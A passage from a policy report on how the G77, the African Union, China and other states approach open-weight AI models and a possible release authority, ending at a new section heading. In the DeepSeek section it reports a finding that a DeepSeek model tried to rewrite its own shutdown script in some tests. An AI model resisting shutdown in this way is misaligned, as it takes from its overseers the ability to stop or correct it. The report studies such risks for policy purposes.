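The Assembly did not define "open" or take a side, so delegates could use the topic to argue for publishing more models or to warn about publishing dangerous ones. The organisers of the first Dialogue made such warnings less likely by sorting the seven topics into four clusters. The UN's page for the Dialogue lists open models with capacity gaps, under "Bridging AI divides", and lists safety as a separate cluster. Governments therefore came to Geneva to discuss open models as a form of access for poorer countries, and would have had to discuss whether AI was dangerous in a different session.

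### September 2025 to May 2026: asking for the technology itself

The G77 included technology transfer among its priorities in its statement of 25 September 2025, at the launch of the Dialogue in New York. It had not mentioned technology transfer in any of its four earlier statements on the panel and Dialogue, so it cannot be said to have publicly asked for it and lost it in the resolution. The group also spoke of "technological autonomy", which is a bigger ambition than access, since a foreign supplier can cut off a paying customer.

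Uruguay took over as chair of the G77 in 2026. In its statement of 13 January 2026, the group specified that technology transfer should come "in particular from developed to developing countries". China publishes most of the capable open models but presents itself as a developing country, so the request is directed mainly at the United States, Europe and Japan. Chinese companies could stop publishing open models without falling short of what the group had asked for. In its statement of 12 February 2026, the group supported the Secretary-General's list of panel members and regretted that a vote had been called on it.

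By April 2026 the G77's requests had become very practical. In its statement of 8 April, the group asked what progress had been made on travel funding, whether there would be interpreters, and how delegations would sign up to speak. It thanked the co-chairs, El Salvador and Estonia, for trying to avoid simultaneous sessions, since many of its delegations are small. It also noted that a proposed Global Fund on AI was missing from the programme, and asked for time to discuss the effects of sanctions and the environmental effects of data centres and mining. The questions about travel and staffing matter for any future institution, because a government that struggles to send people to a two-day meeting would have little influence over a body that tested models all year, even with a full vote on its council.

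The G77 made its most detailed request for access in its statement of 8 May 2026, at a preparatory session in New York. It called for "improved access to data, computing resources, foundational models, and digital public goods", and said such access must be "equitable, affordable and non-discriminatory". It did not specify whether access to a foundation model meant having a copy of the weights or paying to use the model on someone else's server. An American company that sold its service everywhere at a fair price could therefore claim to have met the request in full.

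The phrase "digital public goods" comes closer to openness. The Global Digital Compact counts open AI models as digital public goods if they respect the law and do no harm. Supporters of limits on releasing models could cite that condition, since a model that helped people build weapons would hardly meet it. Elsewhere in the May statement, the group favoured "open and inclusive technological ecosystems" and, in a passage about culture and language, "open, interoperable and culturally responsive ecosystems". The group came no closer to endorsing open source than these phrases.

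The group also said that measures restricting "technology flows" risked widening the AI divide and "must be carefully examined". It probably meant export controls and sanctions, but a ban on publishing model weights would fit the description just as well. The wording is milder than in Havana, where leaders had wanted no restrictions at all, because it allows a government to accept a restriction after examining it.

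Two other passages in the May statement are relevant to a release authority. The group said that "voluntary approaches alone are insufficient to address systemic risks", so it was not against binding rules as such. However, the harms it named were bias, opacity, surveillance and manipulation, not cyberattacks or biological weapons. It also said that an approach excluding most of the world's population would be neither sustainable nor acceptable, and the two-member council that Scher and colleagues propose would be such an approach.

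### Geneva, July 2026

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delivering the G77's statement there, Uruguay's delegation called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". The group set out four priorities: permanent support for capacity building, voluntary financing, a Dialogue that leads to practical projects, and better coordination within the UN. It kept technology transfer as one item under capacity building, but did not repeat the May request for foundation models or the complaint about restrictions.

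The group said that the next divide would increasingly be about "access to the capacity to shape technology". This could be an argument for open weights, but the group did not make it. In ten statements on the panel and the Dialogue from January 2025 to July 2026, it never used the words "open source" or mentioned weights or limits on releasing models.

Open models were nevertheless on the programme, in the session on AI divides, which Senegal's digital minister co-chaired. In the United Nations' *Bridging AI divides* (2026), an automatic transcript, the opening speakers talk mainly about connectivity, skills and computing power. The vice-president of El Salvador, a G77 member, described an agreement with Elon Musk's company xAI that gives every pupil in the country's state schools a free AI tutor. El Salvador obtained this access without needing an open model.

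Attendance figures differ. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, while EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three international lawyers, gives more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the United States took part at working level, with a White House adviser who stressed adoption and economic growth.

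The Dialogue ended with a summary by the co-chairs. As quoted in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, they saw agreement emerging on AI's promise for development, the persistence of divides, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. On divides, they largely adopted the G77's view, writing that investment and "access to relevant technologies and resources" were essential. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* points out that the summary carries less political weight because governments did not negotiate it. They did not have to object to wording they disliked, and the summary does not oblige them to provide money or technology.

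The panel helped the group more than might have been expected after the fight over its structure. According to Tanner and colleagues, the panel found that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15%. The G77 welcomed the panel's report as scientific confirmation of what developing countries had been saying about concentration. But the panel's co-chairs chose not to make policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise its evidence.

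There was also some progress on fellowships, though not through the panel. On the closing day, UN agencies launched a web page that collects their training and fellowship offers, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. The agencies had counted 623 capacity-building initiatives across 66 UN entities, and only 87 of those initiatives involved more than one entity. The page makes existing offers easier to find, but the group had wanted a dedicated programme from the panel.

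Tanner and colleagues note that in the written submissions before the meeting, governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first. The lawyers writing for EJIL: Talk! likewise found that universal access to the technology was the recurring theme on which the Dialogue "could actually deliver some commitments". They found very little in the statements about which forum should keep AI development from endangering peace or security. There was no sign in Geneva that any large group of governments was seeking a body to control releases, or organising to prevent the creation of one.

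The Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs will then have to find the "common understandings" that the resolution calls for, and the G77 will have to decide how much of its May or July wording to press for.

### What members say together and what they say alone

The G77's chair delivers positions that all the members have agreed on, but another member may do the negotiating. Kenya negotiated for the group for eight months in 2025, and Iraq thanked it at the adoption. The group has to leave open any point its members have not settled. In March 2025, for instance, it told the co-facilitators that it was "still having internal discussions" about the panel's secretariat.

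This way of working favours requests that every member can support without giving anything up, such as asking developed countries for money, training and technology. A position on open models is harder to reach, because members would have to agree on something that affects their own companies, suppliers and security services. As with BRICS, though, the group's silence on open models does not necessarily mean that its members disagree. Open source may have seemed less urgent than electricity and internet connections.

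The G77's common statements can omit positions that members hold individually, even those of Uruguay, which spoke for the group throughout 2026. EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights in the statement Uruguay delivered for the G77 in Geneva, but an explicit one in Uruguay's own. At the UN's Open Source Week, Uruguay and Paraguay argued that governments should treat open-source AI as public policy and create and maintain tools in local languages, according to the G20 Interfaith Forum's *UN Open Source Week 2026 Part 4*. Uruguay did not include these proposals in the group's statements that year.

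Morocco was also more direct when it spoke for itself. At a roundtable held around the same event, recorded in the United Nations' *D4SD Hub* (2026), its representative said that "auditable, reusable, and adaptable" models could take countries "from dependency to shared sovereignty", but added that openness was not enough without data, computing power and skills. Third World Network reported that civil society coalitions made a similar point to the Dialogue. In Geneva, Song Haitao, a Chinese member of the UN panel, called open-source AI an important path for the Global South because countries can fit it to local needs. Wang and Chen (2026) reported the remark for Xinhua in *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*. Song's argument serves Chinese developers' interests, but it did not commit the Chinese government because panel members serve in a personal capacity.

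The South Centre, a Geneva-based intergovernmental research organisation of developing countries, went further than the G77 at the same meeting. Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) opens with nearly the same phrase about development, but adds that "open-source AI should be promoted" because this allows local applications, preserves sovereignty and avoids "lock-in to any single tech ecosystem". The South Centre also wants technology transfer to be mandatory, whereas the G77 asked only that it remain part of cooperation. The South Centre's statement names the Global Fund on AI, which the G77 left out of its Geneva statement. The South Centre does not negotiate for the G77, so its statement is better evidence of the arguments being made than of what 130 governments would sign.

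Even the South Centre did not mention model weights or say whether any model might be too dangerous to publish. It asked for "interoperability, not uniformity" in regulation, which would be hard to reconcile with a single worldwide limit on releases. But it also wanted developing countries to help set "safety approaches and evaluation frameworks" and to acquire the means to test AI systems themselves, and a release authority could offer them both.

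## The African Union's Continental AI Strategy and its follow-up

African states negotiated over the UN panel and Dialogue mainly as members of the G77, but they already had a common text of their own, the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024). Its 63 pages cover subjects from irrigation to autonomous weapons, so it gives a fuller picture of what African governments want than a G77 statement can. Above all, they want to use AI for development and to acquire the electricity, data, computers and skills this requires.

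### Drafting, adoption and legal weight

In 2019, the AU's communications committee met in Sharm El Sheikh, Egypt, and asked member states to form a working group on AI. The group was to study a "common African stance", a training framework for the continent and a think tank. In November 2023 the committee approved an outline for a strategy. The AU's Executive Council, made up of members' foreign ministers, endorsed it and told the AU Commission, the organisation's secretariat, to write the full version quickly.

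The Commission held online consultations in April 2024 on AI's benefits, its risks, the capabilities Africa needed, and cooperation. It had a draft by May, and the Executive Council adopted the strategy in Accra in July. In the African Union's *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), the Commission thanked UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, for technical and financial support. UNESCO clearly influenced the final text, in which the AU repeatedly recommends the agency's ethical guidelines, assessment methods and courses.

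Akana and King'ori, in *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy*, point out that all 55 member states sit on the Executive Council. The strategy therefore has the approval of the whole continent, but it is not a treaty, and a government that ignores it breaks no law. The AU "calls upon" governments to write national strategies and find money, and leaves them the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for carrying out the continental strategy.

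The AU does sometimes adopt binding rules on technology. Its members adopted the Malabo Convention on cybersecurity and personal data in 2014, but it came into force only in June 2023. An AU treaty on AI could easily take as long. Akana and King'ori expect data protection laws, which already bind companies in many African countries, to play a key role in regulating AI.

The strategy's summary lists five focus areas: using AI's benefits, reducing its risks, building capabilities, cooperating across borders and attracting investment. A later list adds governance as a sixth. The AU divided the work into fifteen areas of action and two phases. In 2025 and 2026, governments and AU bodies were to write national strategies, set up institutions and raise money. After a review in 2027, the core projects are to start in 2028, and the AU hopes to reach its objectives by 2030. Construction is not yet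 due to have begun, so critics who complain that the AU has built very little are judging it too early, although the fundraising was due by now.

### Open data, local models and foreign suppliers

The AU wrote a great deal in the strategy about open data and almost nothing about open software or models:

| Subject | Treatment in the 2024 strategy |
|---|---|
| Open source | One mention, in a list of things to teach young children: "basic open source or robotics" |
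| Open data | "More openly available datasets", national portals for government data, regional data pools |
| Open science | Shared platforms for researchers |
| Local models | A "Local First" principle and investment in software for African languages |
| Foreign suppliers | Technology from outside Africa "may undermine national sovereignty" |
| Technology transfer | Absent; the AU asks for partnerships and for technical and financial assistance |
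| Release of model weights | Absent |

The AU is ambivalent about open data. It complained that a handful of companies hold most of the data on Africa's population, and it wanted governments to protect personal information. But it also wanted them to publish more of their own data so that local developers could train models on it. Companies in California or Shenzhen can use anything on a public portal too, and they have far more computing power to exploit it. Regional data pools could be open only to African users, though the AU did not propose this.

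The AU worried that AI models trained mostly in English threaten Africa's languages and cultures, and it named the lack of "powerful computers to train large-scale models" as one of the continent's main barriers. It did not consider the cheaper alternative of downloading a published model and fine-tuning it on African languages, although suitable models were already available in 2024. Open weights would help African developers most by making this possible. The Commission may have thought that countries could only build AI or buy it.

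The AU wanted African governments and companies to provide most of the investment, so that the continent would have "sovereign AI capabilities". But the strategy also recommended partnerships with private companies to obtain advanced technology, and the AU has since formed one with Google. According to TechTrends KE's *The African Union Turns to Google on AI as Global Investment Accelerates*, the partnership centers on AI training for public officials, who write procurement rules and draft digital strategies. The article questions whether governments are learning to control foreign systems or to develop alternatives. Officials trained on one supplier's products may well later buy them.

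### Safety and a board to review large systems

The AU listed many risks, including bias, job losses, the theft of indigenous knowledge, data centres' water consumption, disinformation, fraud, cyberattacks and the failure of critical infrastructure. In the passage on military AI, it warned that a system that wrongly predicted a conflict could help cause one, since each side would respond to the other's preparations. The AU took part of its list of security threats from a British government paper. It did not mention biological weapons or that users might remove the safeguards from a downloaded model.

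The strategy proposes that the AU set up an independent regional AI Ethics Board to review applications from research groups that want to build new, "large-scale" AI systems that could greatly affect African societies. The board would resemble a release authority, but it would review systems before they were built, earlier than a release authority would normally act. Its review would be closer to the approval of training runs in the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted.

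The AU set no threshold for "large-scale" and did not say who would have to apply or whether the board could refuse an application. Almost all the systems large enough to affect a whole continent come from the United States and China, and the AU cannot make American or Chinese companies submit to an African board. Still, the proposal shows that African governments accepted, at least in principle, that independent experts should examine some AI systems in advance. The BRICS leaders' statement of 2025 contains nothing comparable.

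### Africa's part in writing global rules

The AU complained in the strategy that rich countries host most of the meetings on AI, and that many Africans cannot afford the travel or never hear of the events. It added that African experts are often at the centre of these discussions, but only after emigrating. It proposed training for diplomats, African bids to host conferences, use of the AU's seat in the G20, and workshops to agree common positions before major events. The Commission would lead Africa's participation in debates on AI governance, including those on the "future planetary and existential risks of AI". This is the strategy's only reference to existential risk, and it does not set out a position for the Commission to take.

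African governments have become more visible since then. A quarter of the countries working on AI standards in ISO, the international standards organisation, are now African, according to African Business' *Africa stakes its claim in global AI governance* (2026). *Africa Takes Eight Seats on New AI for Good Global Commission* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, would co-chair the commission. At a summit in November 2025, the AU and the European Union reaffirmed support for digital infrastructure and "human-centric, trustworthy AI", according to Musoni and Mabika's *How Africa and Europe could create global AI governance rules*.

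Representation in international bodies and at summits does not necessarily bring influence. A study by the Lawyers Hub, a Nairobi organisation, found that African countries had become much better at regulating AI but still had little effect on global rules (reported in iAfrica, 2026). The organisation proposed a $200 million fund to build their capacity to govern AI, and regular talks on regulation between the AU and the EU. Tech Policy Press' *Africa Is Writing AI Rules Faster Than the World Notices* suggests this is because influence over rules tends to follow market size and control of infrastructure. If so, more African delegates would help only a little.

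The African Group, the caucus of African governments at the UN, does not appear to have taken a separate position on open models. It has, however, negotiated as a bloc on other technologies, as in the talks on a pandemic agreement.

### Kigali, April 2025

On 4 April 2025, ministers and officials at a summit in Kigali, Rwanda, signed a declaration that goes further on openness than the AU strategy. They promised to establish "a framework for African open data sets and open AI models" (AI Expo Africa, *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). CADE's *The Africa Declaration on AI* treats this framework as one of the declaration's main points.

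The signatories did not define an open model, but the rest of the sentence is about collecting and digitising data in fields such as health, farming and education. They were evidently thinking of models that Africans would build and share for particular purposes. A release authority would have no reason to examine a model that identifies crop diseases. The signatories did not ask foreign companies to publish anything and took no position on whether the most capable models should be open. Elsewhere in the declaration, they promised "sovereign compute infrastructure" in every region of the continent and an "Africa-first" approach to buying AI.

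Fifty-two states signed the declaration, along with the AU and Smart Africa, an alliance that promotes digital development. Omilana (2025), in *Historic Declaration on Artificial Intelligence Launched at Global AI Summit on Africa*, also gives a total of 54. The AU members missing from the list are the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Tanzania and the Sahrawi Republic. According to Omilana, Smart Africa, the company Qhala and Rwanda's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution coordinated the drafting. The Gates Foundation supported the launch. The declaration therefore came from outside the AU's normal procedures, although the AU signed it, and it is no more binding than the strategy.

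Most of the publicity was about the declaration's $60 billion Africa AI Fund, which would draw on "public, private, and philanthropic capital". The signatories agreed that the fund would exist, but they did not divide the $60 billion among themselves or set a payment date, and no later account of the fund gives any amount paid in. Africa Is a Country's *Africa and the AI race* (2025) gives the correct sum, which it compares to Uganda's entire annual output, but overstates the agreement by reporting that those attending had "committed" to the fund.

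The Africa AI Council, which was supposed to oversee the fund, also started slowly. The signatories placed it under Smart Africa's steering committee, which the AU Commission and the UN's telecommunications agency co-chair. News Ghana's *Africa’s US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* (2026) reported that officials missed the original deadline for naming the council's members, and that its structure and authority were still unclear in mid-January 2026. TechEconomy, a Nigerian publication, describes a council of seven ministers and eight independent members. In March, African Business called it "newly established" and expected it to play a central part in implementation. The council therefore seems to have members, but its powers are unclear.

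### The Peace and Security Council, 2024 to 2026

The AU's Peace and Security Council, a fifteen-member body that deals with conflicts, has made the strongest demands about access. It first met to discuss AI in June 2024, a month before the AU adopted the strategy. Its *Communiqué PSC/PR/COMM.1214 (2024)* calls for developing countries to have "equal access" to AI products and services, and for the "urgent development of a Global Compact on Artificial Intelligence". It also asks the Commission to prepare a common African position on AI's effects on peace, security, democracy and development.

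An affordable subscription to a closed model could satisfy the first demand, as it could the G77's request for foundation models. The request for a global compact matters more for a release authority because it shows that the council was open to worldwide rules on AI, though the council did not say what they should contain. The Global Digital Compact followed three months later.

The African Union Peace and Security Council held a ministerial meeting on AI in March 2025, chaired by Morocco's foreign minister, according to Amani Africa's *Artificial Intelligence and its impact on peace, security and governance* (2025). At a second meeting in April 2026, chaired by Ethiopia, the ministers were much more concerned about control. In *Communiqué PSC/MIN/COMM.1339 (2026)* (2026), they wrote that Africa needed to "shape and control its AI technology", and they supported industrial policies that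 promote "data localization, technology transfer and disclosure of source code" so that Africa could catch up.

Demanding source code is different from supporting open source, because a supplier can disclose code confidentially to a regulator or a customer without giving anyone else the right to see or reuse it. A company could also comply with the ministers' wording by handing over the program that runs its AI model while keeping the weights, which are more valuable. The ministers were probably thinking of ordinary government software, which a country can inspect and maintain if it has the code.

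Data localisation, or keeping data inside the country, is hard to reconcile with the strategy's support for open datasets and for sharing data across African borders. The two texts come from different parts of the AU. The infrastructure department led the work on the strategy, while the council deals with security, and each seems to have followed its usual concerns. *From Optimism to AI Realism* (Dersso and Habu, 2026), written for Amani Africa, a think tank in Addis Ababa, warns of this kind of fragmentation and calls for a single AU framework on AI, based on the AU's existing human rights and data protection rules. Dersso and Habu welcome the council's move from optimism to what they call realism, but want the council to give more attention to autonomous drones, surveillance, unemployment, and the water and energy that data centres use.

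In April 2026, the ministers also asked the Commission to speed up work on the common African position that the council had first requested 22 months earlier. The position covers peace, security, democracy and development, so even the finished text may not address open models.

### Strategies, money and computing capacity

The AU can show the most progress in national strategies. When it adopted the continental strategy in July 2024, it counted six countries with a stand-alone AI strategy: Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal. Some time after the Kigali summit, TechEconomy counted fifteen, partly because it included policies as well as strategies. Roughly forty AU members still had neither.

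Fundraising has produced many announcements but little money. In April 2026, a year after Kigali, the Peace and Security Council asked the Commission to "expedite the establishment of an African Fund for AI". It did not mention the $60 billion fund, which suggests that fund was not yet operating. In February 2026 the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) had launched another scheme, the AI 10 Billion Initiative, which aims to raise up to $10 billion by 2035 (Cape Argus, 2026). Eight months after the launch, UNDP (2026) announced that a delegation had visited the bank to move the initiative "from launch to delivery". In November Akinwumi Adesina, a former president of the bank, proposed another $10 billion fund (Whitehead, 2026).

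The Kigali target is more than 3,000 times the private investment recorded in African AI start-ups in the first half of 2026. Launch Base Africa (2026), which tracks publicly disclosed deals, counted about 14 funding rounds in that period, worth roughly $16 million in total. Two companies, Intella and KERA Health, together raised more than that in 2025.

There is no published figure for the computing capacity the strategy has added. The AU wrote in 2024 that Africa had 1.8% of the world's large data centres and that the continent's existing centres met about 10% of its demand. In January 2026, News Ghana put Africa's share of global capacity at under 1% and reported that some 600 million Africans lack reliable electricity. Yet TechEconomy reports that, outside South Africa, only about a third of data centre capacity is fully in use, because operators have built ahead of demand.

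These figures are compatible because need differs from paying demand. A university may badly need computing power but be unable to pay for it. Empty data centre space also can't be used for AI until someone installs suitable chips and supplies power. The shortage also limits what governments gain from open models, because downloading a model's weights makes a government independent of foreign suppliers only if it has its own machines to run them.

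### Whether the AU has a position on open models

Some African critics doubt that the AU could enforce a position on AI even if it agreed on one. In February 2026 the AU Assembly named Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, as its champion for AI and digital health. Horn Review's *Artificial Intelligence, Data Sovereignty and the African Union* accepts that the continent needs leadership on AI, but questions whether the AU has the institutions to turn an appointment into binding, lasting policy.

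This criticism is fair about enforcement, but a bloc can negotiate without being able to enforce anything on its members. *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?* (Spiniello, 2026) regards the strategy as a way for African states to express shared priorities and coordinate their positions before international talks reach their final stages. The Institute for Security Studies' *PSC Report 185* also asks whether the AU can better coordinate states with differing interests, rather than whether Africa can speak with one voice. African states have practised collective diplomacy before, most prominently in the unified position on UN Security Council reform that they adopted in 2005. If the standard is coordination, the AU has the institutions it needs, and the Commission could hold a workshop on open weights before any negotiation.

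The AU has no stated position on model releases. The 2024 strategy is a development plan, and the later texts add a promise to build African open models and a demand to see suppliers' source code. It is not straightforward to infer a position from these. African governments want local models for health, farming and their own languages, so they would probably resist any approval process that delayed or taxed small models. Their language on sovereignty suggests they would object to a foreign veto. But the AU also proposed its own board to review large systems, and the Peace and Security Council called for a global compact, so they have no objection in principle to international rules or advance review.

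Some African proposals would combine strict limits with help for poorer countries. The *Submission to the UN Call for Written Input* from the Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation, argues that African nations should be able to design their own rules within broad principles. It also calls for firm prohibitions based on human rights, ideally in a global convention, and a global fund to build computing capacity in developing countries. The AU could adopt a similar combination, or demand unrestricted access to every open model, without contradicting anything it has published. Its next scheduled chance to choose is the strategy's mid-term review in 2027, the year the UN Dialogue moves to New York.

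## China, India and the Gulf states: different stakes in open models

BRICS leaders agreed in 2025 to encourage open models, but governments want different things from them. Chinese companies make most of the capable open models. India wants to build its own and works closely with American firms in the meantime, while Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates need American chips. Russia and Iran are under Western sanctions and want technology that nobody abroad can switch off. If a proposal would restrict what companies may publish, these interests will probably influence governments' positions more than the shared wording does.

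### Why Chinese companies give models away

Chinese developers publish their weights largely because of their circumstances. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points to the attention DeepSeek won with an open model in January 2025, which showed other start-ups that they could attract investors and staff the same way. Chinese companies are also short of advanced chips, so they struggle to serve many customers while training their next model, but users who download the weights supply their own hardware. Some of these users may later buy Chinese cloud services. Cheap open models also put pressure on American companies' prices.

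Open release also helps Chinese chipmakers. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, chipmakers can adapt their hardware directly to a model once its weights are public, which reduces dependence on the software built around Nvidia's chips. Chinese chipmakers need this help because it takes about four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia.

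These motives could fade. A Chinese company with plenty of chips and the world's best model would have much less to gain from giving it away.

### China's AI diplomacy

Chinese diplomats present open models as a contribution to development. In *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, delivered at the UN in May 2026, Fu (2026) described China as a provider of "public goods" and urged governments to "promote open-source and accessible AI technologies". Fu also cited China's 2025 Global AI Governance Action Plan. Jiang's list of BRICS members' documents on global AI governance includes five from China since 2023, among them that plan, one from the United Arab Emirates and none from any other member. China therefore comes to negotiations with its own texts, which most of its partners cannot do.

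The practical help has been modest so far. Fu was addressing a UN group on AI capacity building that China leads with Zambia. In two years it had held three workshops in China for nearly 200 representatives.

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China's largest AI event, held from 17 to 20 July 2026, President Xi Jinping said that countries must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster thinks officials have not yet decided how to balance openness with security and control, and disagrees with observers who concluded that Beijing had decided in favour of open weights whatever the risk. Webster points out that Xi's next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable, and that the speech closed with a call for better safeguards against loss of control. The phrase "open source and openness" also dates back to a 2017 government plan, before large language models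 existed.

The conference's closing document, published by Jiemian as *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), has the same balance. It calls open source and openness "vital pathways" to inclusive development, which is more supportive than anything the G77 has agreed to. But it encourages open-source ecosystems only "in a responsible manner" and respects "the independent choices of enterprises", so no company has to publish anything. It also asks leading AI companies to give their models "necessary guardrails" and to protect power, finance and transport systems from the risks of frontier AI. Anyone who downloads a model can remove its guardrails, so a strict reading of that request would count against publishing the strongest models.

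Just before the conference, China founded its own intergovernmental body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement on 16 July to establish it, with headquarters in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The signatories included Russia and Indonesia, and Paulinus's *China, Russia, Brazil, 26 other countries to establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) adds Brazil. With China, at least four BRICS members have joined. Xinhua names only a few of the signatories, and India is not among them.

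China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported. Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was the first country to ratify it and that WAICO had 38 founding members. According to Xinhua, he said China would now work to get the organisation running, with a focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South.

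WAICO's stated purposes do not include testing or approving models, and respect for national sovereignty is one of its founding principles. It would need a new mandate to control model releases. It still matters for access to technology because China's commerce ministry has promised to make technology exports between WAICO members easier. A developing country that joins may get Chinese technology on better terms than one that stays out, which gives governments a reason to join regardless of their views on open models.

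### Beijing prepares to control exports

While promoting openness abroad, Chinese officials have been preparing to limit it. In the summer of 2026, the commerce ministry met with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies to discuss restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. The talks covered open models as well as closed ones, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times based on three unnamed sources. Any limits might apply only to future models. In May, Chinese legal experts had discussed a tiered system in which developers would register basic open-source tools, submit more advanced ones to a security review, and either withhold the most sensitive models from public release or restrict them to use within China.

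A milder proposal followed in October. In *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), or Announcement No. 48, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of technologies banned or restricted from export. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reported that the restrictions would cover models with more than two trillion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. Public consultation closed on 15 November.

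The rules differ according to how a model reaches foreign users. The ministry's explanation, which Xinhua published, distinguishes several cases:

| How the technology reaches foreign users | Treatment in the October 2026 draft |
|---|---|
| A model or paper that is already public | Outside the controls |
| A new open-source release | An automatic licence |
| A restricted model used through an app, a website or a connection to the company's servers | Outside the controls |
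| A restricted model on the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | An automatic licence may be available |
| A restricted model installed locally abroad in other cases | A licence is required |

Under this draft, Chinese companies could keep publishing even their largest models. They would find it harder to install one privately for a foreign customer, as a ministry might request if it wanted a model adapted to its own systems. An automatic licence is close to a formality, and the spokesman said that exporters could in practice proceed as soon as they filed. But because they would still have to file, the government would know about a release in advance, and it could later withdraw the automatic treatment without creating a new procedure.

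The ministries also proposed to ban some exports outright, including technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code. If officials decided that a general-purpose model contained that technology, its developer might not be able to publish the model. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the controls were partly meant to prevent attacks on critical infrastructure, a concern that many Western supporters of release controls share.

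Since 16 October, exporters have had to register certain transfers, including licences for foreign use, and they must keep doing so until the final list takes effect. Within a week, an account linked to Chinese state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). The procedure has not stopped open release so far, but it has given Beijing something like a national release authority, which currently approves nearly everything.

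### DeepSeek's own conditions

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek said in a 12-page policy summary that it remained committed to open weights but would now approve their release separately from its online service. ChinaTechNews reported in *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) that a model cleared for the website will not automatically qualify for download.

DeepSeek will test each model intended for open release for risks involving cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It will run these tests without the filters on its servers, because people who download the weights don't get those filters. About a week earlier, Concordia AI had found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without DeepSeek's safeguards and in 12% with them.

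The company then compares the model with its competitors in each area of risk. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, describes three levels:

- **L1:** The model is weaker than the best open-weight model available. DeepSeek can publish it after the usual safety evaluation.
- **L2:** It matches or exceeds the best open-weight model but not the leading closed ones. It needs a further analysis of unacceptable risks, stricter precautions and the approval of an ethics committee.
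- **L3:** It matches or exceeds the leading closed models. DeepSeek can publish it only if tests show an ample safety margin, again with the committee's approval.

L1 is a moving standard. If a rival publishes a more dangerous model, the best available open model improves, and DeepSeek can release an equally capable model with less scrutiny. This makes sense if the aim is to avoid adding to the risk, since the rival's weights are already on people's computers. But it does little to limit the total risk when several companies are competing. A release authority with a fixed threshold would work differently.

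The committee has at least seven members from DeepSeek's management, safety, legal and product teams, among others. Outside experts take part only by invitation. Liu doubts whether AI companies will keep such commitments when they conflict with commercial interests. Still, a leading Chinese developer now accepts in writing that some weights should stay private, which would make it harder for Chinese diplomats to argue that any limit on publication is an attack on developing countries.

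### Who uses Chinese models

Little good data exists on how much developing countries use Chinese open models. A downloaded model runs on the user's own machines, so its developer cannot count how often people use it. Download counts are a poor substitute, because one downloaded file can serve a whole university or never be used.

Use through company servers is easier to measure. On 30 November 2026 Yicai, the Chinese business news outlet for which Liu writes, reported that Chinese models received nine times as many weekly calls as foreign ones and had led for 31 weeks in a row. That ratio does not show how much of the demand comes from developing countries or separate open models from closed ones, and it leaves out copies that people run themselves. It supports the claim that Chinese models are popular, but not the common claim that poorer countries depend on the models' weights.

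Low prices are probably much of the attraction. In the Straits Times report, Reuters expected costs to rise for many businesses if Beijing limited foreign access. A company or ministry that had already downloaded a model could keep it but would miss later versions.

### Dependence on Western technology

Jiang's report divides BRICS members by how they deal with their dependence on Western chips, software and cloud services:

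| Group | Members | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| High dependence, with steps to limit the risk | India, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates | American data centres in India; US chips for the Gulf |
| Seeking alternatives through many partners | Brazil, South Africa, Egypt | Shared computing networks; AI parks built with Chinese companies |
| Forced self-reliance under sanctions | Russia, Iran | Russian chips; joint Russian–Iranian work on models |

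Jiang expects these differences to hinder joint purchasing and shared computing power within BRICS. They would probably also affect negotiations over model releases, because members that rely on American suppliers have more to lose from offending Washington.

The grouping comes from Fudan University in China and measures dependence only on the West. An Egyptian agency that replaced an American supplier with a Chinese one would appear less dependent, though its supplier would still be foreign. The Fudan report also has a heading about "suppression" by Western countries, which is close to the Chinese government's language, but its facts about American policy come partly from American newspapers and think tanks.

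The three groups leave out China itself, Indonesia and Ethiopia. Ethiopia would be hard to place because only about 55% of its people had electricity in 2022, and whether foreign models' weights are open makes little difference to a town without power.

### India's models and the New Delhi summit

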